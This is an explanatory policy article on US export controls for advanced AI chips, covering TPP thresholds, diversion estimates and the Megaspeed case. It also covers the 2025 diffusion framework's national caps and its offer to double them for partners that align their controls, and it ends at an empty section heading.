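# Trading AI Chip Allowances for Aligned Export Controls: Government-to-Government Agreements in Compute Governance

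## Background: AI chips, export licences and the bargain between governments

A government-to-government agreement on AI chips is a deal, binding or not, in which one state makes it easier for another to obtain advanced computing hardware in return for policy commitments. For export control, the most important commitment is alignment, which means that the partner government adopts and enforces export controls that match those of the United States in scope and effect. The United States is usually the one offering hardware, because American companies design the leading AI chips. It has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Chips that leave the United States lawfully can still reach China through a third country, whose government is often better placed than the US government to stop them.

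### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Both tasks need more than a handful of chips. The chips in a training run work simultaneously for long periods, so they must exchange data quickly as well as calculate quickly. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which cites expert estimates that a training run could need millions by 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A few dozen smuggled chips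 would therefore not be enough to train a leading model, but tens of thousands might be, so governments that bargain over chips bargain mainly over quantity.

Few companies can supply that quantity. Nvidia, the largest American designer, expected to produce four to five million AI chips in 2025. McGuire estimates that Google made around three million of its own, with about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. China's main designer, Huawei, depends on Chinese factories that cannot buy the most advanced production equipment, because the United States and its allies also control its export. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ran from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. Even assuming double the top of that range, McGuire estimates that Huawei's output would have only about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. McGuire argues for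 keeping the controls, and the production figures are uncertain, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by enough to overturn the comparison. It is much less clear how long the gap will last.

### How an export control works

Export controls start from a list. The US list gives each type of item a code, and advanced AI chips fall mostly under the code 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, decides which chips belong there chiefly by their total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines this as

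TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, serves as the common yardstick. It has 528 tensor cores, the units that do this arithmetic. Each performs 512 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, at 1.83 billion cycles a second, by the figures of Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*. Multiplied out, that is 494.7 trillion operations a second, and

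TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the answer is the same. (Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which half the values are zero, but the BIS definition leaves that out.)

The strictest part of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling a larger number of smaller chips instead. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress describes the chip as almost ten times over the threshold, a ratio that fits the 1,600 figure.

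TPP is a useful unit for bargaining because it can be added up over many chips. Licence applicants already have to total it for each item they want to ship, under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, and any other stock of chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents. A government can therefore use TPP to set a chip allowance (the quantity a country or company may receive) or a cap (an upper limit on that allowance). In January 2025 BIS capped most countries at 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that this cap could rise by as much as 100 percent for a country that aligned its controls. TPP is an imperfect unit because it measures capacity on paper and ignores how fast data moves on and off the chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but McGuire reports that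 researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found it performed only 60 percent as well. Two countries with equal TPP allowances may therefore get different amounts of useful computing power.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence, the government's permission for a shipment, depends on where the chip is going, who will have it and what it is for. Requirements by destination are the simplest, and the most severe apply to the restricted countries, which are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. China is the most important of them for AI chips, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

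A requirement by end user depends on who receives the chips. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a restricted country, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A requirement by end use covers particular purposes, such as building a supercomputer in China. In November 2026 BIS added the supply of large-scale remote access, which means letting a customer use chips over a network without taking delivery of them.

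Exporters can still get a licence for chips that require one, and their chances depend on the review policy, the standard that officials apply to the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, they approve unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default. The choice of policy makes a very large practical difference, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change it without amending the control list. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced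 Computing Commodities*, the new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and only if the applicant supplies certain certifications. A state that wants to reward a partner can therefore raise the number of chips it allows, soften the review policy, or drop the licence requirement altogether.

US controls also apply when goods are resold abroad. A dealer in a third country who sells a controlled chip on to China is re-exporting it and needs a US licence, just as the original exporter would. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims jurisdiction over goods that were never in the United States, if their makers used specific kinds of US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* counted this among the novel features of the 2022 controls. The rule matters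 a great deal for AI chips, because a chip made in Taiwan can go into a server in one Asian country and on to a buyer in another without passing through an American port. Legal jurisdiction over such a chip doesn't ensure that the US can enforce its controls in practice.

The present system dates from two sets of rules. In October 2022 BIS required licences for exports to China of supercomputers, chipmaking equipment, and chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. It acted alone, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* said at the time that the long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed. In October 2023 BIS introduced TPP and performance density and extended the licence requirement well beyond China, to 43 countries according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And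 An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. This gave a number of friendly governments a reason to seek access to chips from Washington. BIS did not regard the added countries as adversaries, and it applied a presumption of approval to most applications for them. It said it was worried about diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, and cited reports of Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres abroad.

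### The bargain in its simplest form

Suppose country A limits the chips that go to country B, and some of those chips reach country C, which A wants to exclude. A offers B more chips if B will control onward sales to C. B might enact a rule like Malaysia's of July 2025, which requires permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* attributes that rule to Malaysia's concern for its reputation, so it is an example of the controls but not of the offer of more chips.

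A gains from the exchange only if B's controls stop sales that A's could not. If A's licence rules would have blocked a shipment anyway, B's new law blocks nothing more, and A has parted with chips for no reduction in what C receives. Nor is it enough that B's controls do some good. Take an invented case in which B receives 50,000 chips and a tenth of them, 5,000, leak to C. A doubles the allowance to 100,000, and B's new controls cut the leak to a twentieth. C still gets 5,000. More generally, if B now receives *q* chips and would receive *x* more, and if the share diverted is *d* before the agreement and *e* after it, diversion falls only when

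(*q* + *x*) × *e* < *q* × *d*.

For a doubled allowance, B has to cut the rate of diversion by more than half before A is any better off.

The inequality leaves out factors on both sides. B may be able to hold back goods and services outside the allowance, such as equipment its own firms make or computing power its data centres rent out, which would make A's gain larger than the formula shows. But chips that stay in B still carry risk. A late-2024 Carnegie Endowment article raises the concern that a host government could steal models from data centres on its soil, or seize the data centres outright. A may also value the sales themselves and the prospect of B's economy running on A's technology, but it could get those benefits by simply selling the chips, so they cannot be the reason for demanding export controls in return.

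Carnegie places this kind of exchange within a "strategy of leverage". That strategy sits between one of control, which would keep advanced AI within a small club of allies, and one of diffusion, which would spread American technology as widely and quickly as possible. Some advocates of leverage would ask only for measures connected with AI, such as registries that track where chips are or identity checks on data-centre customers. Others would accept military basing rights or votes at the United Nations. Trading chips for export controls is near the narrow end of that range. As with the whole approach, the main difficulty is that A has to judge how badly B needs the chips. If A asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for little in return, and if it asks for too much, B may turn to another supplier.

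A bargain between governments differs from a company-level approval. Under the validated end user programme, BIS approves a company in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without a licence for each delivery. The items covered vary by company and can include software and technology as well as hardware (Holland & Knight, 2024). Such an approval may come with strict security conditions, and may well protect a single large data centre better than a bargain between governments would. But it places no new obligations on other companies in the country, such as resellers, and does not require the government to pass any law.

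Some chip deals involve money. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the January 2026 change in export policy on the H200 came alongside an increase in US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. A tariff, or a pledge to invest in American factories, may be valuable to the United States, and a single agreement can contain both a payment and a promise on export controls. But the payment does not prevent diversion, and its size is not evidence that the partner has aligned its export controls.

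The bargain is also unequal, unlike a treaty in which every party accepts the same limits and none can change them alone. A draws up the list of controlled items, decides who counts as C, and accepts no limit on its own stock of chips. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, A can also withdraw what it gave. The January 2026 revision took effect the day it was published and needed no foreign government's consent, and a revision that tightened the rules could be just as quick. By then, B may have spent a year getting a new export control law through its parliament.

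## What the United States cannot enforce alone

How much a partner's export controls help the United States depends on what the United States could have stopped alone. Its reach is limited in several ways, but it has also left some of its powers unused.

### Diversion through third countries

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power, and it is about 13 times the cap that BIS set for most countries in January 2025.

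Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips left the lawful supply chain in 2024 or 2025. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI discounts the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second estimate starts from dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. This gives about 700,000, and blending the two estimates gives 660,000.

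The weakest input to the estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

Other estimates are of a similar size, though they are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Its estimate for the whole of 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to count dealers. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass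 smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that into 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 2.1 million H200s. In H100-equivalents, both numbers exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. But SemiAnalysis has not published its chip counts, and if its gigawatt figure includes cooling and the rest of the server, the true number of chips is lower.

Evidence that follows individual shipments covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Customs totals suggest much more diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent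 with smuggling, though customs mismatches can also have innocent causes. Taken together, the evidence makes a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents likely, but it doesn't establish whether the figure is nearer 300,000 or 1.5 million. If the United States does not know how many chips are diverted through a country now, it will struggle to show later that an agreement reduced the number.

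Prosecutions give firmer detail about a few routes. *5G CATS* (2026), an engineering paper on chip trafficking, recounts that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case where the Justice Department seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men. Diario TI separates two figures from that indictment that the press often conflates. An intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years, and at least $510 million of equipment allegedly went on to China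 within a few weeks in spring 2025. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly reached China in 2023 and 2024. No court has convicted the Supermicro or Earthmade defendants.

In the American cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it does not recover the chips. Officials in the countries a shipment passes through have a better chance of stopping it. Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. Tom's Hardware reports that the authorities came across the scheme while investigating drug smuggling. Taiwan's police could act because the exports broke Taiwan's own rules.

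### Chips for rent

Until BIS restricted large-scale remote access in November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could usually rent one legally for ordinary commercial use. US rules governed where a chip went and who received it, so a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor could comply fully "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Some end uses and some blacklisted customers were still off limits.

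Chinese developers used the gap. In March 2025, engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since examined the published weights (the internal numbers of a trained model) of several leading Chinese models. He found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. The weights can show what kind of chip a developer used but not where it was, so the finding is consistent with either lawful rental or smuggling.

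Nobody has a reliable figure for the amount of rented computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at home and abroad, and names remote access and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remote access.

Rental is also harder to detect than diversion. An inspector may find an empty rack if a chip has been diverted to China, but a rented chip stays at its declared location. The inspector has to find out who the customer is and who owns that customer, and the contracts and access records are usually in the host country or with a company there. SemiAnalysis argues, however, that rental from trusted providers lets the United States monitor Chinese users and cut them off, which it could not do if they ran their own chips in China. This is a reasonable argument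 for permitting some rental, but it assumes that someone is monitoring those users.

### Whose officers may go in

American officers cannot enter a building in another country without that country's consent, even if the United States claims jurisdiction over the chips inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls depend on checking end use after the sale, detecting diversion and policing cloud access, none of which the controls themselves provide. Southeast Asian governments have often been willing to help. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered in November 2026 to facilitate American checks. But Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police need evidence that somebody has broken Singaporean law.

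Megaspeed, which builds data centres and rents out their computing power, shows what this means in practice. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese video game company. It took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, became a director; she left the post that November (Scripps News, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

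US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the central allegation concerns the difference of about 50,000 chips. Epoch AI includes this difference in its tally, although its model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went there. An unnamed senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times, in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), that Indonesian police had searched premises of the company's local arm earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found racks that contained no chips and seemed never to have been unpacked, and the official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, cites an allegation that more than $7.5 billion of chips went to Chinese firms. That is far more than the $4.6 billion of recorded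 imports, so if the allegation is right, it must cover later purchases, other companies or higher resale prices.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no illicit transfers, but IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* notes that none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Some of Megaspeed's Chinese connections would also be consistent with a lawful rental business. According to The Citizen's *Spies and silicon chips*, its Malaysian subsidiary pledged assets in 2024 to a Singapore company with links to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A large customer might well ask for such security.

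The case became a scandal in November 2026, when the New York Times reported a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said that some US officials suspected her of spying for China. Beijing rejects the claim, and the US attorney general has said that the Justice Department has not confirmed it. Jensen Huang resigned and returned within two weeks, but neither the allegation nor his resignation helps establish where the chips are.

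The two governments' actions are better documented. The American entries below come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Singaporean entries come from the home affairs ministry's account in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

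| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS officers check the company's site and interview Alice Huang | Police accompany them, interview her and impound her passport |
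| From September 2025 | | Police repeatedly ask for US help in getting information from Supermicro for the wider investigation |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence of false declarations by Alice Huang, warn her for understating her role, return her passport and bar her from re-entry |
| November 2026 | Commerce moves to blacklist Megaspeed; no charges disclosed | Investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues |

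Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the joint check. For more than four months, then, two friendly governments had been investigating the same company separately. Once they made contact, Singapore's police could do things that BIS officers could not, such as hold a suspect's passport. But they still could not establish where the servers had gone after Malaysia, because some of the proof was in other countries' records. Singapore says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore's requests to the Justice Department and the FBI have brought little, which would mean the United States was also withholding help its partner needed.

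Singapore's trade figures alone do not justify the suspicion of smuggling they attract. Nvidia attributes about 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong says that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. A multinational company can place orders through a Singapore office for data centres anywhere in the world. Epoch AI's central estimate puts all smuggled chips at about 3 percent of the world's computing power, so even if every one of them had been invoiced in Singapore, most of the invoices would probably have been for lawful sales.

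Singapore's help would be more useful in investigating company records than in inspecting data centres. More inspections would cover only the 1 percent, and Wong says his government knows exactly how the chips inside the country are deployed. The larger share passes through Singapore only as orders, payments and declarations, and Singaporean investigators can compel companies to produce such records. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four individuals and companies with offences that included fraud in the purchase of servers.

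### The capacity of BIS

BIS has to watch a large and growing number of places. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. A team that inspected one every week would need more than two years to visit them all, and it would still miss the traders and freight companies that handle chips without running a data centre. BIS also has to decide licence applications, and each new country under a licence requirement adds more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that separate deals with every country would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government could handle.

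Megaspeed is a poor example of that shortage, however, because BIS had found the company, obtained the sales records and visited the site by June 2025. Commerce then took 17 months to act against it through the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Standard's *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* (2026), "but Commerce has the pen." People familiar with the discussions told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because a listing might worsen trade tensions with China. His department has denied a report that Bessent challenged him about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July 2026 that Commerce had added no companies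 to the list since October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). More inspectors or a better export control law in Singapore would probably not have made Commerce act sooner.

### Diversion moves

Smugglers can change countries when controls tighten. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that smuggling "cropped up in Southeast Asia" after the October 2023 rules reached the Gulf and Central Asia. In May 2025 they predicted that controls in Southeast Asia would move smuggling again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later BIS imposed licence requirements on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five.

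A new hub can grow quickly. Taiwan, where much AI hardware is assembled, exported $3.4 million of computers to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of this growth may have been legitimate, because Malaysia was rapidly building data centres then and buyers were stocking up before the caps of January 2025 took effect.

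The 2023 controls probably closed some smuggling routes and increased traffic on existing ones through Southeast Asia. The conduct in the Los Angeles case allegedly began in October 2022, the month of the first controls on China and a year before the Gulf needed licences, and it already ran through Singapore and Malaysia. Southeast Asia's big ports, close trade links with China and fast-growing data centre industry would have attracted smugglers anyway. An agreement with one country still loses part of its value if smugglers can reroute through a neighbouring country. If a partner's new controls stop 2,500 chips a year from leaking to China, but smugglers move half of that trade next door, the agreement keeps only 1,250 chips a year out of China, though the partner may have been rewarded for stopping 2,500.

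### Could Washington do it alone?

Asked whether Congress needed to act, Bessent said that "we have all the authorities that we need." His claim has considerable merit. The foreign direct product rule already covers chips made in Taiwan, and pressure on their American designers can work quickly. Nvidia, for example, put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list within about a month of the request for records. The government can prosecute people within its reach and blacklist foreign companies. It can also threaten other governments, since under the November 2026 rule Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

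The concentration of the known cases strengthens this argument. If two buyers account for nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, checking a few very large customers more closely before the sale might stop much of it without any foreign government's help. But large schemes are more likely to attract investigators and reporters, so the known cases probably make smuggling look more concentrated than it is.

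But using these powers requires information that is often held abroad. The foreign direct product rule makes a resale in Malaysia illegal under US law, but BIS still has to find out that the resale happened. A manufacturer knows its own customer but may not know who buys next, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors accuse people inside the supply chain. Officials must identify the right company before an Entity List entry can bind its suppliers, and the people behind that company may trade under another name. Coercion also strains diplomatic relations. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that China needs to produce its own advanced chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that heavy-handed American restrictions could lead such allies to slow their cooperation or roll back existing controls. In that case, a crackdown on Nvidia's exports might help Huawei.

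### What a partner could change

A partner's cooperation helps most with jurisdiction. Local officers can promptly enter a warehouse, demand records and hold a suspect. Their legal powers differ widely by country. Singapore and Malaysia have laws on strategic exports, Thailand has not fully put its framework into effect, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade provisions, according to Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Even in Singapore, breaching US export rules is not in itself an offence, so police investigated Megaspeed over its declarations. If Singapore aligned its controls, prosecutors could bring a case over the unlicensed export itself, though they would still have to prove where the goods went.

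Local inspectors would also take on some of BIS's work if Washington answered their requests for information. Cooperation would reduce diversion but not end it, because demand in China is strong and reselling the chips there is not a crime. A law that covers only goods crossing a border would not stop remote access, because the chips do not move. The partner government would need authority over the services that data centres sell. It would also have to use that authority against paying customers, which is much more to ask of a country like Malaysia, where Chinese demand has helped fill the data centres.

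## The 2025 chip caps and the offer to double them

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS capped the quantity of AI chips that most countries could receive. It offered to raise a country's cap by as much as 100 percent if the government aligned its export controls with those of the United States. The caps and the offer were part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the only US rule that quantified the reward for alignment. BIS abandoned the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Its text is still good evidence of what Washington was willing to offer for a partner's help, although BIS defined the cap increase much more exactly than the help it wanted in return.

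### Three groups of countries

Before the framework, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries. Under the framework, BIS required a licence for every destination and widened the foreign direct product rule to match, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS then sorted countries into three groups and eased the requirement for some of them.

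The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of these places could buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence, once it certified that it would respect certain limits on their use. Companies based elsewhere did not get these terms for data centres they opened in these places. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the restricted countries. Everyone else fell into the middle group, which included India, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, but also Israel, Switzerland and several members of the EU and NATO, such as Poland and Portugal.

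BIS justified the favoured group partly by its members' export controls, crediting them with having "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" in a passage quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Gibson Dunn concludes that the middle-group countries were linked by Washington's belief that they had not yet adopted comparable controls on AI chips and computing power. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) instead describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China policy. The difference matters to a government outside the group because passing an export control law is easier than becoming a closer ally. Export controls alone also don't explain some of the sorting well. Poland and Germany apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, so any gap between their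 controls probably lay in national additions, licensing and enforcement.

### The national cap, in TPP and in chips

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) capped the licensed chips each middle-group country could receive at a combined 790 million TPP from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. Officials would presume approval until a country's total reached the cap, and then apply a "policy of denial". BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of the cap each country had used, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule gave the host government no part in deciding which buyers got the chips, so one large buyer could have used up most of a country's cap before its competitors applied.

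To convert the cap into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. For the H100,

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips,

and a fully doubled cap of 1,580 million TPP comes to about 99,800. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, rounds these to 50,000 and 100,000 "advanced GPUs". GPU is the usual name for the kind of chip Nvidia makes.

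By 2026 many buyers wanted something newer. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counted as BIS counts them, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The same cap then allows

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 chips.

Even a doubled cap would allow only about 43,900 B200s, fewer than the number of H100s under the original cap. The country would not have lost computing power, because each B200 does more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, but it would have fallen behind countries without a cap. If the computing power used in the largest training runs kept growing at the 4.2-fold annual rate that McGuire reports, it would rise almost 18-fold in two years, while the cap stayed fixed for three. BIS gave no figures for later years, but planned to review those allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

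A separate exception covered small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence if neither it nor its parent company was based in a restricted country. These chips did not count against the national cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall below the small-order limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

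These small orders could have added up to a large total. Ten unrelated companies in one country that each bought the maximum for three years would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country's entire cap. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries, and sellers had to notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But buyers certified their own eligibility, so a smuggler who controlled several front companies with no visible connection could have used the exception repeatedly. Raising or lowering the national cap would not have affected this.

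### Two approvals for companies

Large data centre companies could get chips outside the national cap through BIS's validated end user programme for data centres. BIS split this programme into a universal approval and a national one.

Companies based in the favoured group, such as the large American cloud providers, could apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries without a licence for each delivery. In return, a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the favoured group, and an American company had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. Up to 25 percent could go to the middle group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore install up to 250,000 of them in the middle group but only 70,000 in a single country, such as Malaysia,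 so it would need at least four host countries to use its full 25 percent. Since these limits were percentages, a company that bought more chips for its home country could also send more abroad.

National approval was open to companies based anywhere outside the restricted countries, and each approval covered one company in one country. The limit rose almost every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS intended these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

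| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| National cap, fully doubled | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| One company with national approval, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| One company with national approval, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

In early 2025 a company with national approval could have had fewer chips than the cap allowed the rest of its country, but by 2027 it could have had more than six times that cap. BIS used an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how the two limits worked together. Without approval, ABC's licensed chips would count against the host country's cap. Once approved, ABC would have its own allocation, and its chips would no longer count against the country's. The same held for universal approval.

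Both kinds of approval came with demanding conditions. A company had to show that it had no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of restricted countries and that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. It had to report its stock of chips twice a year and open its records to inspection. Applicants for national approval also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. No approved company could train the most powerful closed models in the middle group of countries without further permission. These conditions addressed several problems BIS had struggled to handle from Washington, but they bound only the companies that applied.

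### What a government had to promise

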